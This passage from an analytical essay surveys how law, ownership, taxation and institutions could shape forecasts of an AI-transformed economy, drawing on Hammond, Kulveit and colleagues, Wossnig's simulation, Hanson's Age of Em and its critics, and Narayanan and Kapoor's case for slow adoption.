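Suppose instead that one company owned the supercooperative AI and refused to rent it out. The company's costs in the deep market would be close to zero. With the example's demand curve, it would earn the most by charging 0.15, half the highest price any customer would pay, and it would sell only half as much as the competitive industry. Coders and writers in mixed teams could then sell their own work at 0.15 and earn about 2.1 each, five times the 0.41 in the table. The only difference between the two cases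 would be the rules about who may use the AI.

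## How can law, ownership and government be part of the forecast?

Governments make most of the rules about who may use AI and on what terms. To predict those rules instead of assuming them, forecasters need a theory of what governments do and whose interests they serve.

### What makes a state large or small

Samuel Hammond borrows such a theory from Coase. In the second part of *AI and Leviathan*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, he argues that governments, like companies, take on tasks that would cost too much to arrange by contract. The law could give people property rights over clean air and leave them to bargain with polluters, but taxing pollution is much cheaper.

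Suppose a factory's smoke does $10 of damage a year to each of 1,000 neighbours, and a filter would cost $6,000 a year. The filter is worth having, because it prevents $10,000 of damage. But if each neighbour's agreement costs $20 to negotiate, bargaining would cost $20,000 and nobody would attempt it. A tax that costs $1,000 to run would solve the problem. If AI agents then cut the cost of each agreement to ten cents, the neighbours could settle the matter for $100 without the tax. If AI also cut the cost of running the tax to $50, the government would again be the cheaper choice. As with firms and markets, a forecaster needs to know which cost will end up lower, not just that both will fall. Cheaper bargaining also doesn't prevent free riding, since a neighbour who refuses to pay for the filter still breathes the cleaner air, whereas a government can make everyone contribute.

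Monitoring costs also matter, as they did when railways let Washington inspect its distant tax offices. Hammond doesn't say whether AI will make bureaucracies larger or smaller, but he predicts that companies will do most of the monitoring, because American law restricts them less than it restricts the government and they adopt AI faster than public agencies do. For example, even if AI could detect lies almost perfectly, the Fifth Amendment would let a defendant refuse the test. Another law stops employers from forcing staff to take lie detector tests, but it would be very hard to enforce against an employer who secretly recorded an employee's face and had software analyse it. Hammond therefore expects liberal governments to grow weaker relative to the rest of society.

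Elsewhere the same technology could strengthen the state. Hammond recalls that American foreign policy long assumed communications technology would push autocracies towards democracy. The internet helped topple governments in the Arab Spring, but China's rulers studied those revolts and invested more in surveillance. He also thinks any government that sees AI as a threat to its sovereignty will be tempted to clamp down. His theory gives good reason to expect states to change, but a forecaster can't use it to predict the direction without also knowing what the law lets each state do.

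### If the US government hardly changes

The third part of the series, also from the Foundation for American Innovation, is a conditional forecast in which AI keeps improving while the US government changes very little. Hammond starts with taxis. Cities used to control taxi quality through licences, and then ride-hailing apps did it with ratings and tracking. He reports that in markets like New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 to about 10 percent in five years. He expects private companies to take over other public functions in the same way, without anyone having to abolish the public version. Private platforms could also provide the registers and reputation records that markets of AI agents need.

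In Hammond's forecast, regulators can no longer keep track of the economy by the early 2030s. Tax revenue falls as income shifts from wages to capital and AI accountants make tax affairs more complicated. AI-assisted lawsuits swamp the courts, so companies take their disputes to private arbitrators. Later in the decade, families leave state schools for AI tutors and neighbourhoods buy their own surveillance drones. After 2040, countries fall into three types: police states or Gulf-style monarchies, failed states, and open societies with strong electronic governments like Estonia's.

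The taxi case supports only part of this. New York's taxi commission also licenses the apps' drivers, and in 2018 the city stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing cars and set a minimum rate of pay. The regulator lost control of the market for some years, then regained much of it. Hammond's forecast assumes no such recovery, so it is most useful as a warning about what could happen if governments respond slowly.

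### From lost wages to new rules

Hammond's theory explains how much a state does. Whom it serves may depend on who pays for it and who does the work. Several writers describe a feedback loop between AI and politics, which in outline runs as follows:

1. Machines do more of the work, so wages make up less of national income.
2. The government gets less of its revenue from workers, and strikes do less damage to employers.
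3. Workers lose influence over tax, labour and competition law, and the owners of AI gain it.
4. The new rules let those owners keep more of their income and buy more of the economy.
5. Higher profits and lighter regulation speed up the spread of AI, which leads back to step 1.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest account of the second and third steps. They argue that governments look after people partly because people vote, but also because governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even autocracies have paid for schools because they needed educated workers, and Kulveit and colleagues credit this with helping South Korea and Taiwan become democracies about two generations later. AI could do the work of taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A ruler with automated police also wouldn't have to worry about them refusing orders.

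Their main evidence is the rentier state, a government funded by oil or similar income, which makes it less dependent on its citizens. It can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing the public. In an interview with Forethought, Hammond discusses one such country, the United Arab Emirates, as a preview of government after scarcity. His interviewer supposed that guest workers there live under very different conditions from citizens. If most income came from machines, a country's citizenship law might affect a person's standard of living as much as its labour law does now.

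The loop may start slowly. Wossnig puts taxes on a worker at about a third of labour costs across the rich countries of the OECD. Suppose a government also takes 15 percent of capital income. With a labour share of 60 percent, it collects 26 percent of GDP, and workers pay 77 percent of that. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, GDP is 32 percent above its no-AI path and the labour share is 45 percent. At the same tax rates, revenue would be almost a fifth higher than without AI, though it would fall to 23 percent of GDP. Workers would still pay about 65 percent of that revenue, and they would pay less than half only if the labour share fell below 31 percent. So the government would probably still depend on workers' taxes throughout this decade, even if AI improved very quickly.

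### The bargain between governments and AI companies

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how the rules might change at the third step. Carvalho expects governments in rich countries to exempt AI companies from rules on land use, energy, copyright and data protection, because they need growth to pay for pensions and health care and because the United States fears falling behind China. Lighter regulation and cheaper capital would then let these companies buy their suppliers and customers, bringing more of the economy under the exemptions. Twentieth-century labour and competition laws could therefore cover less and less of what people produce, even if all of them stayed in force.

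Meanwhile, income tax revenue would fall just as more people needed benefits. Carvalho thinks the government would have to "strike a deal" with the AI companies, which would pay more tax in return for a say in how the government spends it.

Some income might not be taxed at all. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory and now pays tax on its profits, wages and purchases. If the family switched the factory to making robots that grew its food and cleaned its house, there would be no sales or wages to tax. The family would still owe tax on the land and the factory if the legislature had passed such a tax.

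Carvalho argues that welfare states exist largely because elites in nineteenth- and twentieth-century Europe feared revolts and strikes, and so shared wealth and power. On this view, if machines did the work and protected the elite, the elite would have no material reason to support a basic income.

Redistribution could add to the problem even if governments wanted it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people who live on state payments can no longer threaten to withhold taxes, while the state can threaten to stop paying them. A basic income would protect people from poverty but make them more dependent on the government's goodwill.

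### Would people let this happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. In their scenario, he writes, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which has seldom happened in history. He quotes the historian Alex Roland, who compares technology to an open door that people still have to decide to walk through. People also act on what they expect. Depositors who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and voters who believe AI will take their jobs can restrict it before it does. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a social upheaval set off by the mere approach of very advanced AI.

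The objection is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they discuss taxing AI and limiting what it may own. They expect such measures to work only temporarily, because countries that adopt them would fall behind those that don't. The main disagreement is about timing. Workers have the most power to resist before AI can replace them, which supports Jedlička's argument. But that is also when the threat is easiest to dismiss. Carvalho cites a 2023 survey in which 62 percent of respondents expected AI to have a major effect on the workforce within twenty years, but only 28 percent expected it to affect their own job.

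The claim that governments serve only those they need is also doubtful. American pensioners do little paid work, yet they receive Social Security and Medicare, and Carvalho himself says that governments can't dismantle the welfare state. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. In 2004 the economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico offered an explanation for the extension of the vote in nineteenth-century Britain that doesn't depend on fear of revolt. They argued that much of the elite wanted politicians to compete by offering public goods, such as clean water, instead of favours to a few.

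These cases suggest that democracies with well-established voting rights could survive a large fall in the labour share, and that the danger is greater where those rights are already weak. None of the cases is a full test, because pensioners have working relatives, and Norwegians still have jobs and pay income tax.

Carvalho presents his scenario as a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome. He also describes an alternative in which anyone can develop advanced AI cheaply, leaving AI companies with much less power over governments and customers. He considered this alternative more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025. Profits might still go to a few companies that build products on the models, as internet profits went to Google and Amazon instead of to equipment makers. Cheap AI would replace workers just as well as expensive AI, so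 it would weaken their bargaining power too.

### When the owner lives abroad

Wossnig's simulation shows how much can depend on who owns AI. It contains 2,000 households, a business sector, a government and the rest of the world, and tracks every payment, so one party's spending is always another's income. Robots work alongside routine workers, and AI alongside office workers. Anyone can build more robots, so competition drives down the profit on them. The owner of the AI model has little competition and charges a licence fee equal to a quarter of the value produced on the office side, or about 13 percent of national output.

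Wossnig models the same economy with a domestic owner, as in the United States, and with a foreign owner, as Britain might experience it. A foreign owner invests the fees in British companies and ends up with 69 percent of the country's capital. With a domestic owner, foreign ownership doesn't rise, but wealth inequality is higher. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all households are equally wealthy and 1 if one household has everything, is 0.60 with a domestic owner and 0.54 with a foreign one. It is lower with a foreign owner mainly because the person who gains the most lives abroad and isn't counted.

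The two cases also call for different taxes. If the owner is domestic, a 5 percent wealth tax reduces inequality to about the level seen with a foreign owner, but the tax can't reach wealth that a foreign owner holds abroad. Ordinary corporation tax collects almost nothing from the fees, because the companies paying them deduct them as a cost. The table shows the effects of other taxes when the owner is foreign.

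| Tax rule | Revenue, share of output | Capital in foreign hands |
|---|---|---|
| No tax on AI or robots | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees as they leave, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI levy, with servers at home | 5.2% | 48% |

The robot tax is easy to collect, because robots can't leave the country while they work in it, but it falls on the less profitable part of automation. The tax on licence fees takes 30 percent of fees worth 13 percent of output, which leaves the owner with less to spend on British companies. Revenue also depends on where the owner's accountants record the fees. When Wossnig assumes the owner can shift them to a low-tax country, revenue from a combination of these taxes falls from 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output. Whether the AI runs on servers in London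 or Oregon makes no difference to any of these results in the long run.

The 69 percent figure needs more caution than the ranking of the taxes. In the basic version, a foreign owner can spend its fees only on domestic assets. If it took them all as imported goods instead, it would end up owning none of the country's capital, but output would be 25 to 30 percent lower because companies would invest less. The size of the fee is also an assumption. Competition from free models could reduce it to zero, which would end the loss of ownership but leave the government no fees to tax. If the owner responded to a tax by supplying less AI, output could end up about a fifth lower than without the tax.

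Unlike in the models by Acemoglu, Korinek and Epoch AI, ownership is an outcome in the simulation, but tax law is still a fixed input. Wossnig says the simulation also leaves out lobbying, threats to withdraw the technology and retaliation by the owner's government, among other things. AI might also change what a company is, which is his "moving structure" problem, so he trusts the simulation to show which taxes reach the fees, but not to predict percentages.

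### Why political forecasts are hard to test

The feedback loop could have more than one stable outcome. Suppose that when AI's owners receive more than half of national income, they can get their taxes cut every year, and their share rises by two percentage points a year. When they receive less than half, voters get those taxes raised, and the share falls by two points a year. After ten years, a country that started at 51 percent would be at 71, and a country that started at 49 would be at 29. A forecaster who could measure the share only to within three points couldn't tell whether such a country's share would rise or fall, even if they understood the loop perfectly.

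Hammond finds a similar idea in Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson, who describe liberty as a "narrow corridor" between a state so strong that it becomes despotic and one too weak to protect anyone. Switzerland and Afghanistan both have mountains and strong local loyalties, but only Switzerland is inside the corridor. AI could push a country out on either side, so evidence that AI will disturb the balance doesn't show whether the state will become too strong or too weak.

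Some of these forecasts would also be hard to prove wrong. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues say that people might lose influence while growth is fast, public services are good and elections continue. In a worse version, people can't afford food or housing. Both prosperity and poverty would therefore fit the theory. A commenter on the paper's Alignment Forum page asked for more concrete scenarios and empirical claims. Kulveit and colleagues do propose measures, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation, but they don't say what values would be evidence against their theory.

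A testable version would need a number and a date. For example, a forecaster could predict that if wage taxes fall below half of a democracy's revenue, then within ten years its spending per schoolchild will fall relative to similar countries. Researchers could already check this against countries that found oil.

### A grid of rules and abilities

Forecasters don't have to predict what a legislature will do if they define each scenario by its rules as well as AI's abilities. Karger and colleagues' three scenarios varied only the abilities. The grid below, built from Wossnig's results, varies both. In the first column of results, AI assists office workers. In the second, AI companies replace companies that employ people, and the AI companies can also charge higher prices. Each percentage is the share of the country's capital that foreigners own.

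| Rules | AI assists staff (fees about 13% of output) | AI replaces whole companies (fees nearly half of output) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign owner, no tax on AI or robots | 69% | 95–99%, with the government close to insolvency |
| Foreign owner, robot tax, AI levy and home servers | 48% | Below 60%, with the government solvent |
| Domestic owner, no wealth tax | No rise, but a wealth Gini of 0.60 | No figure |

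With no taxes on AI or robots, moving from weaker to stronger AI adds 26 to 30 percentage points to foreign ownership. With stronger AI, the taxes reduce foreign ownership by at least 35 points. A forecast of who will own the economy could therefore depend more on tax law than on how strong AI becomes. Wossnig gives no figures for stronger AI with a domestic owner. The fees would stay in the country, so foreign ownership should not rise, but inequality among residents probably would.

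The grid addresses some objections to political forecasts. Each row shows what would follow from a choice, so a forecaster can use the grid and still accept that people choose their laws. The forecaster can also include several stable outcomes without predicting which will happen. Each figure can be tested, because it could turn out to be wrong in a country that met the conditions.

To turn the grid into a prediction, a forecaster would still have to judge how likely each row is, which is hard because the owner's government may object to the taxes. Wossnig notes that the United States threatened several countries with 25 percent tariffs over taxes on digital services. Canada has since repealed its tax, India has dropped a similar one, and Italy has agreed to reform its own. The middle row may therefore be least likely in small countries that depend on American trade. But the fees grow as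 AI improves, so a government that would drop its tax when they are 13 percent of output might keep it when they are nearly half.

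## What does a forecast of a whole economy with new institutions look like?

Wossnig's grid changes a few tax rules and leaves companies, jobs and cities much as they are. In a transformed economy, these would all change together and affect one another. *The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, is the most detailed attempt so far to describe such an economy.

### From cheap copies to new cities

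An em, short for brain emulation, is a computer model of a particular person's brain, with that person's memories and habits. Hanson assumes that, perhaps within a century, companies will be able to scan a brain, copy the em as often as they like, and run it faster or slower than the original. He then uses standard economics, psychology and physics to predict wages, work, cities, law and family life under those conditions. Where he needs a number, he takes the most likely value or a simple one.

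A company that needs a thousand programmers could copy its best one a thousand times. Copies competing for work would push wages down to little more than the cost of the computers they run on. Once companies have scanned 1,000 people who compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to at most about four times that cost. Humans couldn't earn a living at such rates, so they would retire and live on their investments.

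Those investments do very well. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, partly because new workers take long to raise and train. In Hanson's economy, factories produce workers as fast as they produce machines. He estimates the new doubling time in two ways. First, today's factories can produce machinery equal to their own in one to three months. Second, if the next era speeds up growth by about as much as farming and industry did, the economy will double every week to month. Hanson settles on a month, which means 4,000-fold growth in a year. He expects the whole era to last only a year or two, but a typical em, running at 1,000 times human speed, would experience it as one or two thousand years.

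Employers copy only the best workers, so most wages go to about 1,000 "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. Clan members trust each other more than relatives do. They borrow money, accept legal liability and negotiate pay as a group. "Spurs" do most of the work. These are copies that an em makes at the start of a working day and that end or retire when it is over. An em who works 12 hours a day needs hardware for all 24, so a copy that exists only during working hours costs half as much. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, though a spur can't later use what it learns on the job. Employers also copy whole teams that work well together. Firms become larger and better managed, with bigger market shares and lower profit margins.

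The speed of light limits how far apart ems can live. If a person reacts in a tenth of a second, an em running 1,000 times faster reacts in a ten-thousandth. Light can travel 15 kilometres and back in that time, so two such ems can talk without a noticeable delay only if they are within 15 kilometres of each other. A one-hour flight would feel to them like about 40 days. Hanson therefore predicts a few extremely dense cities, with cooling pipes filling about half their volume and auctions rather than zoning boards allocating space.

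Hanson derives a new organisational form, the clan, from the cost of copying. Forecasts that hold institutions fixed leave out such forms. But each step in his argument relies on earlier ones. If a conclusion needs five steps and each independently has an 80 percent chance of being right, the conclusion has about a 33 percent chance. Hanson was similarly modest about his analysis, which he expected to be a useful guide to at least 30 percent of future situations if his main assumptions held, and to at least 10 percent regardless.

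### What Hanson keeps fixed

Hanson lets organisations change but keeps the basic institutions of a market economy. He assumes that markets are competitive, regulation is light, people keep what they own, and no world authority restricts the copying of ems. He also assumes that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them, so ems still think like people. His critics mostly attack these assumptions.

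The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, disagrees with him about the legal status of ems. He argues that most people wouldn't regard ems as human, so the law wouldn't either (quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*). On Econlib (2016), he adds that an owner could make a few dozen copies of an em, use life-or-death incentives to find out how hard they can work, and then punish any other copy that does less. Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work, and that nobody motivates the world's most productive people that way. He also thinks wages would be too low for slave-owning to be very profitable. That holds if ems earn barely more than their hardware costs, but if they earn four times those costs, an owner could keep up to three quarters of their pay.

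The legal status of ems would also change the measured labour share. Hanson expects wages to make up a growing share of world income because ems do nearly all the work and collect wages for it. In Korinek and Suh's scenarios, the labour share falls towards zero because the machines' earnings go to their owners. If courts treated ems as property, the labour share in Hanson's economy would also be near zero, even with the same technology and output.

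Caplan finds monthly doubling the least credible of Hanson's claims. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published on Bet On It, he argues that zoning rules, scarce materials or any essential job that ems do badly would hold growth back. He would be amazed if ems even doubled today's growth rate. Hanson replies that people could have said the same before farming or industry, when obstacles delayed faster growth but didn't prevent it.

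Delays hinder growth less than fixed limits do. Suppose factories could double their capacity every month, but each new factory had to wait a year for a permit. Capacity would still double about every five months, some 35 times as fast as the economy does now. A fixed limit on the number of factories, or on the supply of some mineral they need, would eventually stop the doubling. So Caplan's zoning boards would prevent the growth Hanson forecasts if they refused permits, but not if they were only slow to grant them.

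The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), doubts that ems would keep thinking like people. Employers could give them the equivalent of a perfectly targeted stimulant, or control their feelings of reward directly. Researchers could test changes on thousands of copies and restore any they damaged from a backup. Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em* that ordinary minds are useful. He says that breaks make people more productive, wandering thoughts turn up hidden problems, and friendships help at work. He thinks many copies of Alexander, mostly unaltered, would be in demand in an em economy, since Alexander wrote long essays on top of a demanding full-time job.

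This is a good argument about the start of the era, which is all Hanson claims. But researchers running at 1,000 times human speed would do ten years of work in under four days. Most of the book's detail depends on human psychology, which would soon stop being a guide to the workers if those researchers found a way to redesign minds.

Hanson also predicts some institutions because they would be efficient, such as companies that make decisions with prediction markets, a technique he helped invent. Alexander compares this with the engineer John Watkins's prediction in 1900 that English would drop the letters C, X and Q. Hanson cites Watkins as a success, but Alexander judges only 8 of Watkins's 28 predictions even somewhat correct.

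Even a small chance of confiscation adds up in an economy that runs this fast. Hanson hopes that ems will respect human property because ems rely on the same laws themselves, much as workers today don't rob pensioners. Caplan calculates that if each generation of ems had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the chance of a seizure within one calendar year would be about 40 percent. Hanson says he offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee.

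Caplan later checked claims from five random pages and called the book 80 percent wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson set aside four claims, mostly because he thought Caplan had misread them or quibbled over a word, and counted 12 disagreements among the other 19, or 63 percent. Half of the 12 came from Caplan's belief that employers would choose robot-like, obedient ems. Without them, the figure falls to 31 percent. Nobody can check these claims against events yet, so the audit measures only how plausible another economist finds them. It also shows how many details can depend on one assumption.

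### How far ems are from present AI

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have mapped all the connections in several adult fruit fly brains. But no method can yet record the individual signals of nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The report estimates that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. The Allen Institute, one of whose scientists contributed to the report, expects emulating a human brain to take a few more decades.

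Hanson expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. AI experts he met had told him that their fields had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance in twenty years, which implies that covering all of it would take 200 to 400 years. Alexander objected that Hanson preferred these conversations to published surveys of hundreds of researchers, who expected human-level AI within 50 years. Alexander was right, since AI agents already carry out software projects with many steps and run small shops, while nobody has emulated even a mouse's brain.

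In a later post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson nevertheless raised his unconditional estimate to 80 percent. He argued that ems would run on the same fast hardware as other software and win back many jobs from it. They might, but they would enter an economy that AI had already changed instead of creating the next economy themselves.

A language model also isn't a rough version of an em. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. An em would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

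Some of Hanson's conclusions follow from copying alone, and these should apply to AI agents too. Pay for a task that an agent can do won't stay far above the cost of running another copy, training costs little per copy when spread over a million copies, and a company can duplicate a team that works well. But his conclusions about sleep, retirement, religion and trust within clans depend on the copied minds being human. Hadfield and Koh raise the same issue when they ask how well economists' models of people can predict what AI agents will do.

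### Firms made of one mind

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumes AI can do basically anything a person can. He imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with AI copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies would review every piece of code and handle every negotiation, then pass what they learned to a central "mega-Sundar". Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing power for this central AI, because one good decision could be worth billions.

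Such a firm could also copy its staff to start a hundred equally good companies in other industries, which a successful company today can't do. Competition would then select among the copies. Following Coase, Patel expects firms to become much larger as communication inside them gets easier. He doubts that one firm will take over everything, because a firm's internal plans can drift away from what customers want, and profits and losses correct them. He also expects shareholders to have more trouble controlling a company when its AI managers know everything about it and the shareholders know almost nothing.

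Hanson and Patel both assume that minds can be copied cheaply, but Hanson's ems can't combine what separate copies have learned, so the economy needs clans, teams and markets to coordinate them. Patel's AIs can merge their knowledge, so a company can work almost like one mind. The agents that struggled to pool their facts in Anthropic's experiment could only send each other messages, so the experiment didn't test the direct merging Patel describes.

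Patel calls himself "25% sure" that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work. Like Hanson, he keeps markets, profits and private ownership in his forecast. If shareholders lost control of their companies, legislators would probably change company law, and Patel doesn't work out how they would change it.

### Other ways to build the forecast

Hanson and Patel reason in words. This lets Hanson cover topics as different as cooling pipes and swearing, but readers can't change one assumption and work out exactly what follows. Other methods cover less but are easier to check.

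Economists use equilibrium theory to look for a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Imas, Koh and Legg used it to calculate the size of firms. Agent-based simulations, such as Wossnig's model, give households, companies and governments rules to follow and track what happens step by step. In a newer version, language models replace the written rules, and each is given a description of its circumstances and chooses what to do. Planners can also write a set of scenarios and look for a policy that works reasonably well in all of them.

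| Method | Holds fixed | Can reveal | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium theory | Goals, technology and rules of competition | Where wages and firm sizes settle, and sudden thresholds | Measure its inputs, and apply it to an earlier technology |
| Agent-based simulation | Decision rules and the kinds of deal allowed | Chain reactions, and who ends up owning what | Start it in a past year and compare the results with history |
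| Language-model agents | Habits learned from existing text | Responses that no programmer wrote down | Run the same experiment with people and with other models |
| Scenario set | The list of scenarios and policies | Policies that fail in a plausible future | See whether events fall outside the set |

Language-model agents seem the most promising for studying new institutions, because one might propose an arrangement that its programmer never thought of. But these agents learned from text about present institutions, so if one founds an ordinary company with salaried staff, the reason may be its training rather than any advantage of companies. The method is more reliable for predicting how AI agents themselves will trade, because the simulated traders then resemble the real ones, though a new generation of models could behave differently.

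*Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) checks a simulated economy against real data. Its simulated households learn from data on real ones, and economic theory determines how the households' decisions affect the rest of the economy. The simulated and actual distributions of household consumption overlapped by 94.9 percent, though changes in individuals' working hours were harder to predict. Forecasts of output, consumption and productive capital for 2024 came within 0.8 percent of the actual levels, but in a normal year, assuming that the previous year's growth rate will repeat often gives about as close a forecast. The model did worse at abrupt turning points such as the 2020 pandemic, and a change of institutions would probably be even harder to predict. Mi and colleagues list evolving institutions among the obstacles.

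Scenario sets avoid some of this difficulty because nobody has to decide which scenario is most likely. The tax system in the earlier example takes a third of labour costs and 15 percent of capital income. If the labour share fell from 60 to 10 percent, its revenue would fall from 26 to 17 percent of GDP. A single rate of 26 percent on both kinds of income would raise 26 percent of GDP whatever the labour share, but it would nearly double the tax on capital straight away, which might discourage investment. A government would have to decide whether protecting its revenue against a fall in the labour share is worth the possible loss of investment.

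*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND drafted mostly by language models under human direction, recommends this approach. It compares the approach to defence planning, where officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. It also recommends that governments name events that would make them revise their plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself, or automating more than half of AI research. But a set of scenarios can't protect anyone from a future that its writers failed to imagine. If every scenario includes companies and salaried jobs, a policy can pass all the tests and still work only in an economy that has both.

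### A procedure for one institution

To decide which new institutions to include, a forecaster can take one existing institution at a time:

1. Name the problem that the institution solves.
2. Ask whether AI removes that problem, leaves it unchanged or makes it worse.
3. Ask who would gain from replacing the institution, and who could block the change.
4. Name early signs that the forecast is right, and signs that it is wrong.

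The salaried job solves several problems. Employers often can't say in advance what work they will need, which was Coase's explanation. They also can't always judge each piece of work well enough to price it, so they pay for time and supervise. Workers want a steady income. Governments use payrolls to collect taxes and, in many countries, to organise pensions and health insurance. These functions are fairly well established, but a forecaster has to judge which problem matters most, and someone who considers only Coase's will expect salaried jobs to disappear sooner.

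AI affects each of these problems differently. Agents can take on unplanned work immediately, so employers need fewer people on call. Software can measure routine work more closely, which makes it easier to pay by result. But somebody has to check what the agents produce. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, describes the paper *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, in which machines do most of the labour and people mainly monitor and verify it. It is difficult to pay checkers by result because serious errors may be rare or come to light only years later. A salary therefore suits this work well. Workers would want a steady income even more if jobs became less secure, though that wouldn't make employers more willing to provide one.

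A simple calculation can help show which employers would change. Suppose a company pays an accountant $80,000 a year for 1,600 hours of work. Freelancers would cost $100 an hour, including the time spent finding and briefing them, so the same hours would cost $160,000. If AI takes over three quarters of the work, freelancers can do the remaining 400 hours for $40,000, and the company saves money by ending the job. But a company with four such accountants would still have 1,600 hours of work, enough to keep one of them busy full-time. Salaried accountants would then become rarer in small companies, and large companies would keep fewer of them. This forecast relies on two more judgements, that AI will take over about three quarters of the work and that one person can do what is left of four jobs.

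Small companies and the platforms that find freelancers for them would gain from the change. Employees and their unions would resist it, and a legislature that depends on payroll taxes might class many freelancers as employees. The order in which AI takes over jobs matters too. In *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history, the first companies without human workers appear in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks. Over the next few years, AI replaces managers in many companies, but human boards remain. People keep much of the physical work until cheap robots arrive in the late 2030s. In that case, salaried jobs would outlast human managers, as they already have in Andon Labs' San Francisco shop. Predicting who would win a political fight over employment law takes more judgement than any other step in the procedure, and a careful forecaster would work through more than one outcome.

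The answers suggest that if payroll taxes and job-based insurance stay as they are, then when AI does most office work, most people who still work for pay will be employees, but more of them will work for large organisations and check what machines produce. A growing share of job advertisements for reviewers would be early evidence for this forecast, as would small companies turning to freelancers faster than large ones. If large companies began paying their checkers by the task, or insurers sold freelancers cheap cover for missed mistakes, that would be evidence against it, because companies would then have less reason to keep checkers on staff.

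The forecast also needs a numerical threshold for failure. About nine in ten American workers are now employees. A forecaster could say that the forecast has failed if that share falls below eight in ten while payroll taxes and job-based insurance are still in place. The choice of eight in ten is a judgement, but publishing it in advance makes a failure harder to explain away.

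## Will institutions change fast enough to matter?

A forecast that salaried jobs will move to large organisations also needs a date. Someone forecasting the 2030s can mostly assume that companies and laws won't change if they take fifty years to adjust to AI, but that assumption will make the forecast wrong if they take five.

### The case for decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because a new ability has to pass through stages before it affects output. Narayanan's slides of the same title for a World Bank conference divide the process into four stages.

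| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Unreliability |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning, and safety concerns |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Reorganising companies, changing laws and norms |

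A better AI model speeds up invention and probably helps with product development. It does much less for adaptation, where a company has to reorganise its departments or a legislature has to amend a law. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

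They add that AI is arriving in workplaces that have long used computers. Earlier software already sped up the tasks that were easy to speed up, so the remaining obstacle is often a regulation. Some gains also cancel out. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI, each can file more and better documents without the court reaching a better decision.

Narayanan's slides also suggest that slow adoption holds back invention, because AI now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did for decades. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the assumptions behind slow timelines, raises the same possibility by asking whether anyone can develop human-level AI in isolation from the real world. Mathematics is a counterexample, since AI learned to solve open problems without first spreading through the economy. But a computer can check a proof, while a new way of running a hospital ward has to be tested in a hospital.

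Narayanan and Kapoor draw a useful distinction between deployment and diffusion. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day. Most American doctors use AI, but that includes uses such as transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

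The ChatGPT example also supports the other side. Use of the reasoning models rose dramatically when OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, so a product change removed a barrier that users hadn't overcome in a year. AI agents might remove more such barriers by learning how an office works, instead of making its staff learn how to use AI, but a product can't remove legal barriers such as licensing laws.

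### What the advocates of slow change now say

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor said little about recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, but conceded in a footnote that it would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended the framework as correct "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs, and added that the jobs of the future will be radically different. By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, were founding a research organisation whose work would include measuring progress towards self-improvement. They wrote that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change".

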